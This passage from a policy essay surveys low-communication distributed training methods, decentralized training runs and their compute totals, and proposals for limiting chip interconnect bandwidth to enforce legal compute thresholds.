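Charles and colleagues tried values of H up to 300 and found that less frequent exchanges raised the loss, but by less in larger models. They also simulated the bandwidth needed to train a 671-billion-weight model with the design of DeepSeek-V3, assuming that each step took 20 seconds. For the chips to spend half their time computing, ordinary training needed links of 324 gigabits per second between sites, while DiLoCo with H = 100 needed 4.3 gigabits per second.

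DiLoCo with a single replica, which saves no communication, had a 0.1% to 0.4% lower loss than ordinary training at every model size. It also worked better with large batches, which let a developer use more chips at once and finish sooner. A company might adopt DiLoCo inside one building because it trains models better, so a regulator who found it in a developer's software could not infer that the developer intended to hide anything.

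### Smaller and steadier exchanges

DiLoCo reduces the total data sent, but each exchange still needs a fast link for a short time. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) divided the model into fragments of a few layers each and exchanged them in turn. With H = 100 and two fragments, the replicas exchange the first at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the second at steps 150, 250 and 350. The replicas still exchange each fragment once every 100 steps, so the total does not change, but each exchange is half the size. In their experiments, fragments of three layers from a 24-layer model cut the peak bandwidth by a factor of eight.

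The replicas also keep training while a fragment is being sent. By the time the average arrives, each replica has changed its own version of those layers, so it blends the average with that version. A delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. Finally, Douillard and colleagues sent each number in the pseudo-gradient in four bits, enough for little more than its sign and rough size, and saw no harm to the model.

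The Streaming DiLoCo paper compares its full method with ordinary training on a model with 1 billion weights, trained on 250 billion tokens. Both methods reached a loss of 2.45. Ordinary training exchanged 4,418 terabytes between the two groups of chips, while Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11, about 400 times less. Exchanging only every 100 steps accounts for a factor of 100, and sending each number in fewer bits accounts for a further factor of 4. The paper estimates that over a link of one gigabit per second, the ordinary run would take 1,097 hours instead of under 7, while the streaming run would take just under 9.

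For the 10-billion-weight model exchanging every 500 steps, four-bit numbers would lower the average from 4 MB per second to 1 MB per second. Sending fragments would also replace the large burst every 83 minutes with smaller, more frequent transfers, so the end of a round, which stands out in DiLoCo's traffic, would be much less distinct.

Replicas can compress further by sending only part of the pseudo-gradient. In Top-k compression, each replica sends only its largest entries. Douillard and colleagues found that this damaged the model. Sarfi and colleagues had the same problem when they added Top-k directly to DiLoCo. They suspected that the outer momentum was the cause, because it keeps repeating the few large entries that are sent until they dominate.

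Their solution, SparseLoCo, removes the outer momentum and uses error feedback instead. Each replica keeps a record, e, of what it has not yet sent:

total = β × e_old + Δ_i
message = the largest entries of the total, in two bits each
e_new = total − message

Suppose a weight's pseudo-gradient is 0.02 in every round, β is 0.95, and the replica sends only entries above 0.05. The total for that weight is 0.02 in the first round and 0.039 in the second, so the replica sends nothing for it in either round. In the third round the total reaches 0.057, and the replica sends it. Small but persistent changes are therefore sent eventually. Because e accumulates past changes much as momentum does, it also appears to serve the same purpose.

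With eight replicas of a 512-million-weight model, ordinary training made 2,445 exchanges of 1.02 GB each, or about 2,500 GB in total. DiLoCo with H = 15 made 163 exchanges totaling 84 GB. SparseLoCo also made 163 exchanges, but each message was only 17 MB, for a total of 2.8 GB, about 1/900 of the total for ordinary training. SparseLoCo's loss was 2.70, close to ordinary training's 2.69, while DiLoCo's was worse at 2.76. These totals count only the messages each replica sends. Each replica also receives messages from all the others, so the amount it receives grows with the number of replicas.

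Compression has limits. When Sarfi and colleagues reduced each entry from two bits to one, the loss rose to 4.79 and the model was useless. When they sent the same number of entries but chose them at random instead of taking the largest, the loss was 2.98.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) later used SparseLoCo to train a much larger model, with 72 billion weights, over the internet. The replicas computed for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds communicating. They exchanged updates through commercial cloud storage, so an analysis that linked machines only by direct traffic between them would not have connected the replicas.

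### Unreliable and mismatched machines

DiLoCo and its successors assume that each site has enough chips to hold a whole replica of the model. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for machines too small for that. It divides the model into pipeline stages and assigns a group of machines to each. For every small portion of data, the software picks one machine per stage, choosing faster machines more often. If a machine drops out, the software sends its work to another in the same group. If a stage loses too many machines, some machines from other stages switch to it and download its weights. Training can continue as long as every stage has at least one machine.

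A slow network can handle this traffic more easily as models grow. In a simplified pipeline where each stage multiplies two n × n matrices, the arithmetic grows with n^3 and the amount of data to send grows with n^2. Doubling n means eight times as much computing and four times as much data, so the traffic per second falls by half. Ryabinin and colleagues call this the square-cube law of distributed training. They trained a model that reused its 1 billion weights across layers to act like one with about 13 billion, using low-power chips with connections below 200 megabits per second. The chips were in "preemptible" machines, which a cloud provider rents out cheaply and can take back at any time.

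SWARM's network traffic differs from DiLoCo's. Its machines pass data between stages continually, without long pauses, but each machine's partners keep changing. An observer would have to combine records over time to identify the whole group.

Unreliable hardware is a problem even for companies with the best equipment. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds, and in conventional training one failure can stop the whole run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes a method developed at Google to address this, in which replicas don't have to wait for one another.

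In this system, each group of chips is a "learner" that trains its own copy of the model. A separate program, the "syncer," holds the shared weights and runs on ordinary processors. The model is divided into 24 fragments, and the syncer updates one at each step. It collects that fragment from whichever learners are ready, averages the versions and sends the result back. It can proceed with a single learner, but waits briefly for more if there is time. Learners that have processed more data since the last update count for more in the average. A learner that fails misses some updates and catches up when it returns.

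The team tested this by simulating failures while training a model of 5 billion weights. At the failure rate of a 1.2-million-chip cluster, eight learners did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training, even when software let it drop failed chips and continue. The two models had nearly the same average scores on text and image tests. In runs without failures, the method matched ordinary training at up to 9 billion weights. However, the million-chip cluster was only simulated, and the physical experiments used thousands of chips.

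The learners don't need identical chips either. In another experiment, half of them used one type of Google TPU and half used another, and the slowest learner ran 18% behind the fastest before the team added further variation. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. When it needed only one learner to proceed but waited briefly for others, the share of useful time rose to 100%, with similar test scores. Without the brief wait, the average score on image tests fell from about 37 to 26.

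Learners can also join partway through. In one test, a run that started with four learners grew to 16 whenever spare chips were available, and finished in 62% of the original time.

These features remove some of the evidence available in conventional runs. When one learner fails, the others keep running, so the chips no longer all stop and restart together. A list of the chips taking part on one day may be incomplete a week later. But the learners exchange data almost entirely through the syncer, so it is an obvious place to look for the members of a run. The syncer contains no AI chips, though, so a license on AI chips would not cover it.

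More recent methods relax the pattern further. Instead of merging all replicas exactly, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) mixes them partially, which keeps their differences small. *AutoLoCo* (2026) lets H change during training, so the exchanges no longer come at fixed intervals. A rule based on one version's timing would soon be out of date.

### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

All the methods described so far try to reduce communication between chips that would normally need a lot of it. Reinforcement learning needs much less to begin with, because most of its computing goes into writing answers, and machines working on different answers don't need to communicate with each other.

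The answers also take a long time to generate. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), models that reason at length can produce 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens for a single problem. *Laminar* (2025) reports generation times of hundreds to thousands of seconds per answer. By comparison, sending the weights of a 72-billion-weight model to 127 other machines inside a fast cluster takes less than 1.6 seconds.

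In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-weight model using computers supplied by volunteers and other contributors around the world. Inference workers, which could be consumer-grade machines, downloaded the current weights, generated answers to mathematics and programming problems, and sent them back. Other machines checked that the workers had used the right model. A central group of training machines then updated the weights and distributed the new version through relay servers. The workers did most of the computing and didn't need to communicate with one another.

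The steps overlap, so no machine has to wait. While the new weights travel, the workers continue generating answers with a slightly older version. This works only if the version is not too old. INTELLECT-2's relay servers kept the last five versions, and the system usually rejected answers from older ones. *ECHO-2* (2026) and *RollArt* (2025) set similar limits. Some methods tolerate less delay. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) notes that even a short delay can be a problem when a model learns from a teacher's judgment of its latest answers.

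An inference worker's traffic resembles that of a machine serving customers, except that the worker receives new weights after every update or every few updates. The weights of a 32-billion-weight model in 16-bit form take up 64 GB, while a 10,000-token answer takes up about 20 kilobytes. Frequent deliveries of new weights are the best sign that a machine is helping to train a model.

That sign is becoming weaker. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that about 99% of the weights, in the 16-bit form that workers use, do not change from one update to the next. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes this to reinforcement learning's steps, most of which are too small to change a 16-bit number. The trainer can therefore send only the weights that changed, and the worker can reconstruct the new model exactly. For the 32-billion-weight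 model, that would cut a delivery from 64 GB to roughly 0.6 GB.

The training machines are easier to find because they still have to combine gradients with one another, either at every step in a conventional cluster or less often with a method like DiLoCo. They must also track which workers send them answers. INTELLECT-2 recorded each worker's contributions in a shared ledger, and a regulator who located the trainer of a similar run could use such a record to add the workers' compute to the run's total.

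## The scale and efficiency of training on dispersed chips

Most of the evidence for low-communication training comes from experiments with fairly small models. A few groups have trained larger models over the public internet. No published run of this kind has come near the legal thresholds, so there are only estimates of what reaching them would cost.

### Runs over the public internet

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 (2024) has 10 billion weights and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. At its peak, the run used 112 H100s in 14 nodes of eight. The nodes alternated between training separately for about 38 minutes and exchanging updates for about 8 minutes, so the chips were computing 82% of the time. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that the run used 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold.

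Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues presented in March 2026, has 72.7 billion weights and learned from 1.1 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per weight for each token, which gives

6 × 72.7 × 10^9 × 1.1 × 10^12 ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP,

or eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1. The model is seven times larger, yet each exchange took about 70 seconds instead of 8 minutes, because the replicas compressed their updates more than 146-fold. The chips spent 94.5% of the time computing.

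Prime Intellect approved each contributor to INTELLECT-1, while anyone with suitable hardware could join Covenant-72B. In Covenant-72B, a validator program tested the updates on small samples of data, chose up to 20 contributors for each round and rewarded useful work. An average of about 17 contributed per round. At least 70 took part over the whole run, but Lidin and colleagues cannot give an exact number because they counted blockchain registrations, which can change owners. The organizers of such a run can therefore calculate its total compute without knowing exactly who supplied it.

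Each of these contributors needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips, which ruled out hobbyists with gaming computers. Cruz says in *Orion-100B* that the chips cost about $50 an hour to rent, so almost no one could afford to join.

Covenant-72B performs about as well as conventionally trained models of similar size from a few years earlier. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, it scored 67.1%, while Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023, scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored lower, 80.6% against 84.3%. The models learned from different data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the training method. INTELLECT-1 scored only 32.7% on MMLU, where random guessing would score about 25%. Jack Clark wrote in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been happy to use a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it might seem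 old-fashioned in 2026.

Some projects have reported models with more weights, but their runs were much smaller. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, trained the 100-billion-weight Orion-100B for about two days in 2026, on 48 chips in five American data centers. The run reached roughly 65% of the speed of chips in one place. But it covered only 1.1 billion tokens, so by the same rule of thumb it used about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, around 1/700 of Covenant-72B's total. The company 0G reports a 107-billion-weight run, but describes it as a proof of concept of 4,000 steps over a simulated internet link. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a trillion-weight run planned on Covenant-72B's network. That run would be much larger than Covenant-72B's if it trains on a comparable amount of data.

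| Model | Setting | Weights | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Orion-100B | Internet | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 |
| Llama 2 70B | Company cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| Grok 4 | Company cluster | not public | not public | 5 × 10^26 |

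The last row is the largest training run for which Epoch AI has an estimate, though newer models may have used more compute. That run used about 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B's. Prime Intellect went back to a central cluster for INTELLECT-3, the successor to its reinforcement-learning run INTELLECT-2.

### Companies with several data centers

When Google or OpenAI trains one model in several data centers, it can connect whole campuses with dedicated fiber, so the sites can exchange far more data than contributors with ordinary internet connections. The main reason these companies use several sites is electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* discusses building data centers near power plants that each have a few hundred megawatts to spare, and running them as a single cluster. In one example, 4,800 kilometers of fiber connect 23 sites with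 a total of 10 gigawatts.

The industry is moving toward training across multiple sites. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reported in November that clusters of this size were outgrowing single data centers, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on networks to join sites in different regions. But companies still concentrate chips where they can. The record power capacity of a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Sur (2026), in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, describes the network in OpenAI and Microsoft's largest training clusters, which they used to train their latest frontier models. The chips in these clusters still train in step with one another, and the network design allows for well over 100,000 of them.

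A regulator would have little trouble finding these runs, because the sites are enormous and the fiber between them takes years to contract and build. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel of the research company SemiAnalysis saying that Microsoft alone had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion. The regulator would still have to check the total compute that the company declares for each run.

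### Rahman's efficiency model

A developer who has plenty of money and wants to avoid detection is a harder case. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, simulated this case to find out how much of the computing would be useful. The simulated developer keeps every site below the strictest registration threshold in the literature and connects the sites at 100 megabits per second.

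The simulator starts with the raw compute, which is every operation the chips spend on training, and multiplies it by an efficiency factor:

C_local = C_raw × η

Here C_local is the amount of compute that would give the same result if all the chips were in one well-connected cluster. The efficiency factor is itself a product:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

The first factor, η_H, accounts for infrequent synchronization. Rahman models it as 1 − α × log10(H), where H is the number of steps between exchanges and α shrinks as models grow. For a model with 250 billion weights, α is about 0.05, so exchanging every 50 steps gives 1 − 0.05 × 1.7 ≈ 0.91. In Rahman's scenarios, infrequent synchronization wastes 2% to 10% of the compute. Compression wastes less. After Covenant-72B, Rahman set η_comp to 0.99 for 150-fold compression.

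The factor for divergence between replicas, η_rep, matters most. Rahman compares training to walking downhill, where two replicas may descend parallel valleys and their average may be on the hill between them. The factor ranges from 0.15 to 0.90, rising with larger models and falling with more replicas. The last factor, η_act, is 1 unless the developer splits each copy of the model across sites, which must then compress the intermediate results they send each other.

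A further correction concerns the size of the model. For any amount of compute, there is a best balance between the number of weights and the amount of training data. DeepMind's "Chinchilla" research in 2022 put it at somewhat more than 20 tokens per weight. A small site has too little memory for a large model, so a developer with a great deal of compute ends up training a small model on far too much data. Rahman multiplies by a penalty, χ, to find how much well-allocated compute in a single cluster would produce an equally good model:

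C_quality = C_local × χ

At 10^25 FLOP of local-equivalent compute, the efficiency η is about 0.37, so the chips must perform 2.7 × 10^25 operations. Synchronization and compression together can account for a loss of only about 11%, so divergence causes nearly all the rest. Rahman estimates that such a run would cost about three times as much as one in a single cluster. The delay on long-distance links hardly matters, because sending an update takes far longer than a signal's round trip.

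Increasing the training compute from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP multiplies the hardware cost by more than a hundred, to several billion dollars. Rahman adds that the cost would rise much less if the developer could use larger sites.

Even at that price, the model would be a disappointment. In the 10^26 scenario, the chips perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations. With η at 0.39, these are worth 10^26 in a single cluster. But the model is so small for its data that χ is only 0.21, which leaves

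2.5 × 10^26 × 0.39 × 0.21 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

More than nine-tenths of the compute is wasted. The rest matches Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, although better training methods would now get more out of that amount. Raw totals therefore exaggerate what a widely dispersed run can produce. A regulator who added up the chips' meter readings would find two and a half times California's threshold, but a central cluster could train an equally capable model with a fifth of the threshold.

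### How far the estimates hold

Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with models of at most 16 billion weights and at most 16 replicas. The larger scenarios extrapolate from these results by a factor of at least 10 in model size and up to 250 in the number of replicas. Covenant-72B provides a partial check, and Rahman finds that it matched or exceeded the simulator's predictions. But it had at most 20 replicas, so it provides little evidence about runs with hundreds or thousands.

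Epoch AI made a rougher estimate of the same loss. Going from one node to eight is about equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5, and extending that pattern to 10,000 nodes gives a factor of six. For the few dozen sites in Rahman's 10^25 scenario, the pattern gives a factor of about two, close to the two and a half that Rahman attributes to divergence. Both estimates rely on the experiments by Charles and colleagues, so they don't independently confirm each other.

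The 10^26 scenario is even less certain because it splits each copy of the model across sites, and Rahman's best guesses for that method rest on little evidence. With more pessimistic values and eight pipeline stages, the useful compute of a 2,000-node run falls by about half.

The data requirement may be a bigger obstacle. Rahman assumes that the developer never runs out of fresh text and acknowledges that this is generous, since the largest scenarios need "tens of trillions" of tokens. The simulator's own figures imply more. The model in the 10^26 scenario has 180 billion weights, so at six operations per weight per token,

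2.5 × 10^26 / (6 × 180 × 10^9) ≈ 2.3 × 10^14 tokens.

The run would need 230 trillion tokens of training data, about 16 times what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The developer would have to repeat data many times or generate more, and a model learns less from each repetition.

Time is another generous assumption. A very long run makes little sense while chips and methods are improving, because a competitor who starts later with better ones will finish first. Rahman uses a formula that divides one by the sum of the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, algorithmic efficiency and spending. At today's rates the longest worthwhile run is

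1 / (0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25) ≈ 0.38 years,

or four and a half months. The cost estimates instead assume 740 days, which fits a world where a treaty has slowed AI progress. Rahman writes that six-month runs would still pass the relevant thresholds by wide margins. That may be true of the proposed treaty's own limit of 10^24 FLOP, but chips that need two years to reach 10^25 will do only a quarter of that in six months. To finish sooner, the developer would need more chips, and probably more replicas, which lowers efficiency again.

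Some errors have the opposite effect and make dispersed training look less efficient than it is. Before Covenant-72B, the simulator's standard setting was 16-fold compression, and one published run raised it to 150-fold. Companies also often train small models on extra data because small models are cheaper to run, so a moderate excess is not pure waste. The excess of 51 times in the 10^26 scenario is well beyond moderate. Rahman also models only pre-training, the stage that needs the most communication.

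Reinforcement learning should spread across dispersed chips more efficiently. In INTELLECT-2, the scattered machines that generated answers used four times as much compute as the machines that trained the model. However, Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 did worse than the model it started from, and they are unsure whether the dispersed training was the cause.

### Who could pass a threshold this way

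Epoch AI's forecast covers decentralized networks, in which many parties pool their chips. The largest training runs on these networks have grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year, while frontier runs have grown about five times a year. If both trends continued, the networks would catch up around mid-2031. Epoch AI considers decentralized training at that scale technically feasible, but it doubts that the networks can gather enough chips to keep growing so fast and thinks they are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

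Two existing networks suggest how large a training run on dispersed chips might be. Folding@home, in which volunteers lend computers for protein research, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. At that rate, a network could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulation and AI training are very different workloads, so this number is only a rough guide. The Bitcoin network, where participants earn money, contains equipment worth about $30 billion. The same sum spent on AI chips could support a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

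A training run on dispersed chips can fall short of the frontier and still cross a legal threshold, because the thresholds stay fixed as the frontier advances. Covenant-72B would have needed 21 times as much compute to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and about 210 times as much to reach 10^26. If compute grows 20-fold a year, a successor would pass the first mark in about a year and the second in less than two. I would not put much weight on a trend based on so few runs, but even a network the size of Folding@home would be enough to reach the EU's threshold.

 

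A public network is easy to find because it has to advertise for contributors. Covenant-72B's organizers announced the run, disclosed its size and released the finished weights. A regulator would find it harder to decide whom to hold responsible.

The debate over whether dispersed training defeats compute thresholds is mostly about well-funded developers. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), Dean Ball considered mass volunteer training unlikely and was not worried about the leading companies. Ball worried that another actor might split a run into three or four pieces, each too small to trigger a cloud provider's know-your-customer check. Rahman reaches a similar conclusion by calculating that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed threshold from sites below every proposed reporting limit.

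Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that such fears were overstated. They said only around a dozen companies owned enough data-center capacity for a frontier model, even counting all their sites together, so a government could watch those companies. The article also argues that joining many small sites would require conspicuous amounts of new fiber. Covenant-72B has weakened that argument, because its contributors needed no more than 500 megabits per second to download updates and 110 to upload them.

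The argument about ownership is stronger, but it applies to frontier training runs, and a fixed threshold takes less compute to reach. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s worldwide at the end of 2025. Just 29,000 H100s, about 0.2% of that total, can reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI also finds that frontier labs do not use most of the world's AI compute. There are therefore more than a dozen owners to watch, and the number will keep growing.

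Licensing would help with that list. An owner of 29,000 licensed chips has to name them all at each renewal, whether they are in one building or a hundred, so moving them apart does not hide how many there are. Dividing them among several owners, or renting them from several providers, hides the total much better.

Licensing would not, however, make dispersal expensive. The steep costs Rahman describes arise because the developer keeps every site tiny to avoid registration, and developers would have no reason to do that under a per-chip budget. A developer with licensed chips could instead use eight large clusters, which Epoch AI estimates would lose only about a third of the compute's value.

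## Limiting which chips can be linked

A regulator that cannot tell which chips are working together could prevent chips from working together without permission. Replicas of a model must exchange updates during training, but copies of a finished model can answer users without contacting one another. Slow links between groups of chips should therefore block large training runs without affecting most inference. Developers would get fast links for approved runs, and nobody would have to work out afterward which chips took part.

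### Fixed sets of chips

Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed a scheme called Fixed Set in 2024. Fast links work only inside a small, pre-authorized group of chips, and an owner cannot easily network those chips with any others.

The size of the group determines how quickly a conventional run can add up operations. At the rate used earlier for H100s, a group of 128 would reach the EU's threshold in

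10^25 / (128 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 2 × 10^8 seconds,

which is about six years. California's threshold would take 62. Handing the half-trained model to a second group would not speed this up, since only one group works on it at a time. A Fixed Set therefore makes sequential structuring very slow, whereas a per-chip budget does nothing about it.

A regulator enforcing a domestic threshold could allow larger groups of linked chips than a treaty that bans large runs. With 1,000 H100s, a developer would need about 290 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, so universities and startups could train their models without asking for permission. But a low-communication run would then need fewer groups, and such runs lose less quality with a few large replicas than with many small ones.

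Manufacturers would have to build a Fixed Set into new chips, so it wouldn't cover the millions already in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposed getting the same effect with network equipment. Each node would connect to the others through a device with a physical switch that sets the link speed to either 400 gigabits or 1 megabit per second. Inspectors could check the switch in person or through security cameras, without seeing any code, data or weights.

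A government can remove the limits on chip links that it has retrofitted. Scher and Thiergart compare this risk to the United States' withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal, and say that an agreement meant to last decades would need more permanent limits. They also say that easy removal could be an advantage, since countries could restore fast links if large training runs became safe.

### How low a cap has to be

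A useful bandwidth cap is above what inference needs and far below what training needs. Scher and Thiergart calculated both requirements for Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights, on nodes of 128 H100s. Ordinary training needed 131 GB per second in each direction, and text inference needed 85 KB per second.

They then assumed training that would be much harder to block, in which a developer exchanges updates 100 times less often and compresses each one 100-fold. That leaves 8.1 GB to send every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB per second. Their suggested cap is 1 megabit per second, or 125 KB per second. At that speed, each exchange takes 18 hours instead of about ten minutes, slowing the run roughly 100-fold.

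Scher and Thiergart took the compression figure from fine-tuning experiments and called the combined estimate rough. Covenant-72B's pre-training run has since compressed updates more than 146-fold, so the assumption was reasonable but left no safety margin. How often the replicas exchange updates matters just as much. If they did so every 500 steps instead of every 100, the same cap would slow the run by a factor of only about 20.

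A developer could also use pipeline parallelism, which divides a model's layers among the nodes. Instead of gradients, each node would then send intermediate results for every token. Scher and Thiergart considered a very deep model spread over 128 nodes and found that the cap would let through 12.5 tokens per second. Even with a 100-fold allowance for compression and other savings, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's was.

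Under the cap of 125 KB per second, honest users would need 75 days to load Llama. Scher and Thiergart would therefore allow the fast setting for a short time, perhaps once every 48 hours. Replicas could in principle use the same window to merge, because sending an uncompressed update takes only about 16 seconds at 400 gigabits per second. But by then each replica would have trained alone for nearly 28,000 steps, while the longest interval in the original DiLoCo experiments was 2,000 steps. A window that lets data in but not out would be safer still, because it would let users load a model but prevent replicas from sending the updates they need to merge.

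Images and video are another difficulty because they contain far more data than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest that many nodes could handle only text, while others serve images under closer supervision.

The owner must also have no other way to connect the nodes. Scher and Thiergart point out that a hidden radio link as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough for distributed training. They suggest metal enclosures that block radio signals, random inspections, and control over the supply of network equipment. They rate the feasibility of caps with these measures as high and expect development to take less than two years.

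### The July 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this idea in a small experiment with two nodes, each with two A100 chips, joined by a link of 100 gigabits per second. A monitoring program on each node read the network counters and sent the readings to a central database every 15 seconds. In their proposed protocol, the verifier supplies this program and sets the threshold, while the inspected company installs the program and vouches that the readings are accurate and complete.

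The forbidden work was training either an 8-billion-weight Llama model or a smaller mixture-of-experts model, and the permitted work was inference. Training sent 2 to 3 GB per second between the nodes, compared with about 10 KB for text queries and peaks of 700 KB for images. Video produced less traffic than images because each clip took so long to compute.

Based on these results, Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose an alert threshold of 1 MB per second. They added a second alert for more than 2 GB in an hour, because a monitor that takes a reading every 15 seconds can miss short bursts.

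They then trained the Llama model with DiLoCo, exchanging updates every 500 steps. Total traffic between the nodes fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The link was idle most of the time, but each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 MB per second, far above the threshold. The alert detected the run because DiLoCo reduces traffic by communicating rarely, but uses as much of the link's bandwidth as it can during each exchange.

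An alert only tells someone about a transfer, which still goes through at full speed. A hard cap slows the transfer itself. An update for 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB in 16-bit form, so at 1 MB per second one exchange would last

16 × 10^9 / 10^6 = 16,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours.

Ordinary training would have to wait 4.4 hours after every step, while DiLoCo would wait that long only after every 500 steps. If a step takes ten seconds, the DiLoCo run would alternate between 83 minutes of training and 4.4 hours of waiting, and would take about four times as long as without the cap. That is a large slowdown, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin mean slowdowns of around 100 times when they call a reasonable limit prohibitive. The compressed exchanges described earlier could remove much of the remaining delay for a model this small, though the prototype did not test them. The same cap would be a bigger obstacle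 to larger models, because their updates take longer to send.

A cap on transfer speed and a volume alert work well together. A transfer held to 1 MB per second never sets off the speed alert, but it moves 3.6 GB an hour, which is enough to set off the volume alert.

The results are weak evidence of how well monitoring would work against a company determined to cheat, because the monitoring program runs on that company's own machines. The program also covered only the main network card and the connections inside each server, while a real system would have to watch every link, including the separate networks that administrators use. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest signed readings from secure hardware as a stronger option. They report that the engineering company Amodo Design has already built a bandwidth limiter for individual server trays. It runs on a data processing unit (DPU), a programmable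 network processor that can work separately from the server's main software.

Better hardware would not help with kinds of training that need little communication. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning, or fine-tuning methods such as LoRA that train only a small number of added or selected weights. The machines that write answers in reinforcement learning are doing inference, which a cap deliberately permits. They need new weights regularly, but the 0.6 GB of changed weights in the earlier example would take only ten minutes to send at 1 MB per second. A cap could keep the training machines inside one node and still miss most of the chips whose operations count toward the run-level total.

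### Looser caps for faster chips

As chips get faster, an honest node also sends and receives more data. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design by the verification technology company Lucid Computing, uses a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips as its node. Lucid estimates that the rack can read up to 450,000 tokens per second. Text at that rate, with encryption and web formatting, takes 5 to 6 MB per second, and requests full of images could take 30 to 60 MB. Lucid therefore sets its cap at 1 gigabit (125 MB) per second, a thousand times Scher and Thiergart's.

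The table shows how long one uncompressed update for a model of 671 billion weights, about 1.34 TB, would take under each proposal.

| Proposal | Chips in a node | Cap per node | Time to send 1.34 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s | 125 KB per second | 124 days |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 A100s | 1 MB per second | 16 days |
| Lucid Computing | 72 GB200s | 125 MB per second | 3 hours |

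Lucid relies on memory requirements to make up for the looser cap. Its example is a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times its estimate for Anthropic's Fable. Training it takes about 480 TB of memory, so a single replica would have to span at least 16 racks that constantly exchange data through the capped links. DiLoCo would not help, because it reduces communication between replicas, not within one.

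A second measure makes it hard for one rack to send its results to another. A router that both sides have agreed on assigns every request to a rack at random. With both measures, Lucid estimates that training the 60-trillion-weight model would take at least 350 times as many chip-hours as normal. A run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy 10,000 racks for about four years.

Lucid calculated these figures with Anthropic's Claude, and when it published the design, it had not yet built the system or tried to attack it. The slowdown also depends on who assigns racks to routers. An operator who controlled the assignment could reduce the slowdown to as little as 25-fold, so Lucid wants an auditor to assign the racks at random and reassign them regularly.

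The design is much weaker against models that fit in one rack, and a developer can cross a legal threshold by training one. In the simulation by Charles and colleagues, DiLoCo needed 4.3 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy half the time on a 671-billion-weight model. At 1 gigabit per second, the run would take about five times as long as with unlimited bandwidth. Random routing would add little to this delay, since every replica needs the same merged update. Lucid says its estimates do not cover models of this size, although it expects the cap and the router to keep such runs from using many racks efficiently.

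A single rack could also reach the EU's threshold in about 400 days, at Lucid's figure of 2.88 × 10^17 FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic. Because racks are becoming more powerful, a legal limit on group size would need regular revision, as the thresholds themselves do.

Operators would also lose some convenience. Under Lucid's design, a node may only receive requests and return answers. If a model needs to search the web or run a program, software outside the node has to do it and send the result back as a new request. Lucid thinks that large commercial services could adapt with modest changes, but that researchers who debug models interactively or write their own low-level code would find the rules much more disruptive.

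### Recording traffic with network taps

A network tap copies the traffic on a link, so an auditor can later check both the content and the amount of the data. On optical fiber, the tap can be a simple splitter that diverts part of the light.

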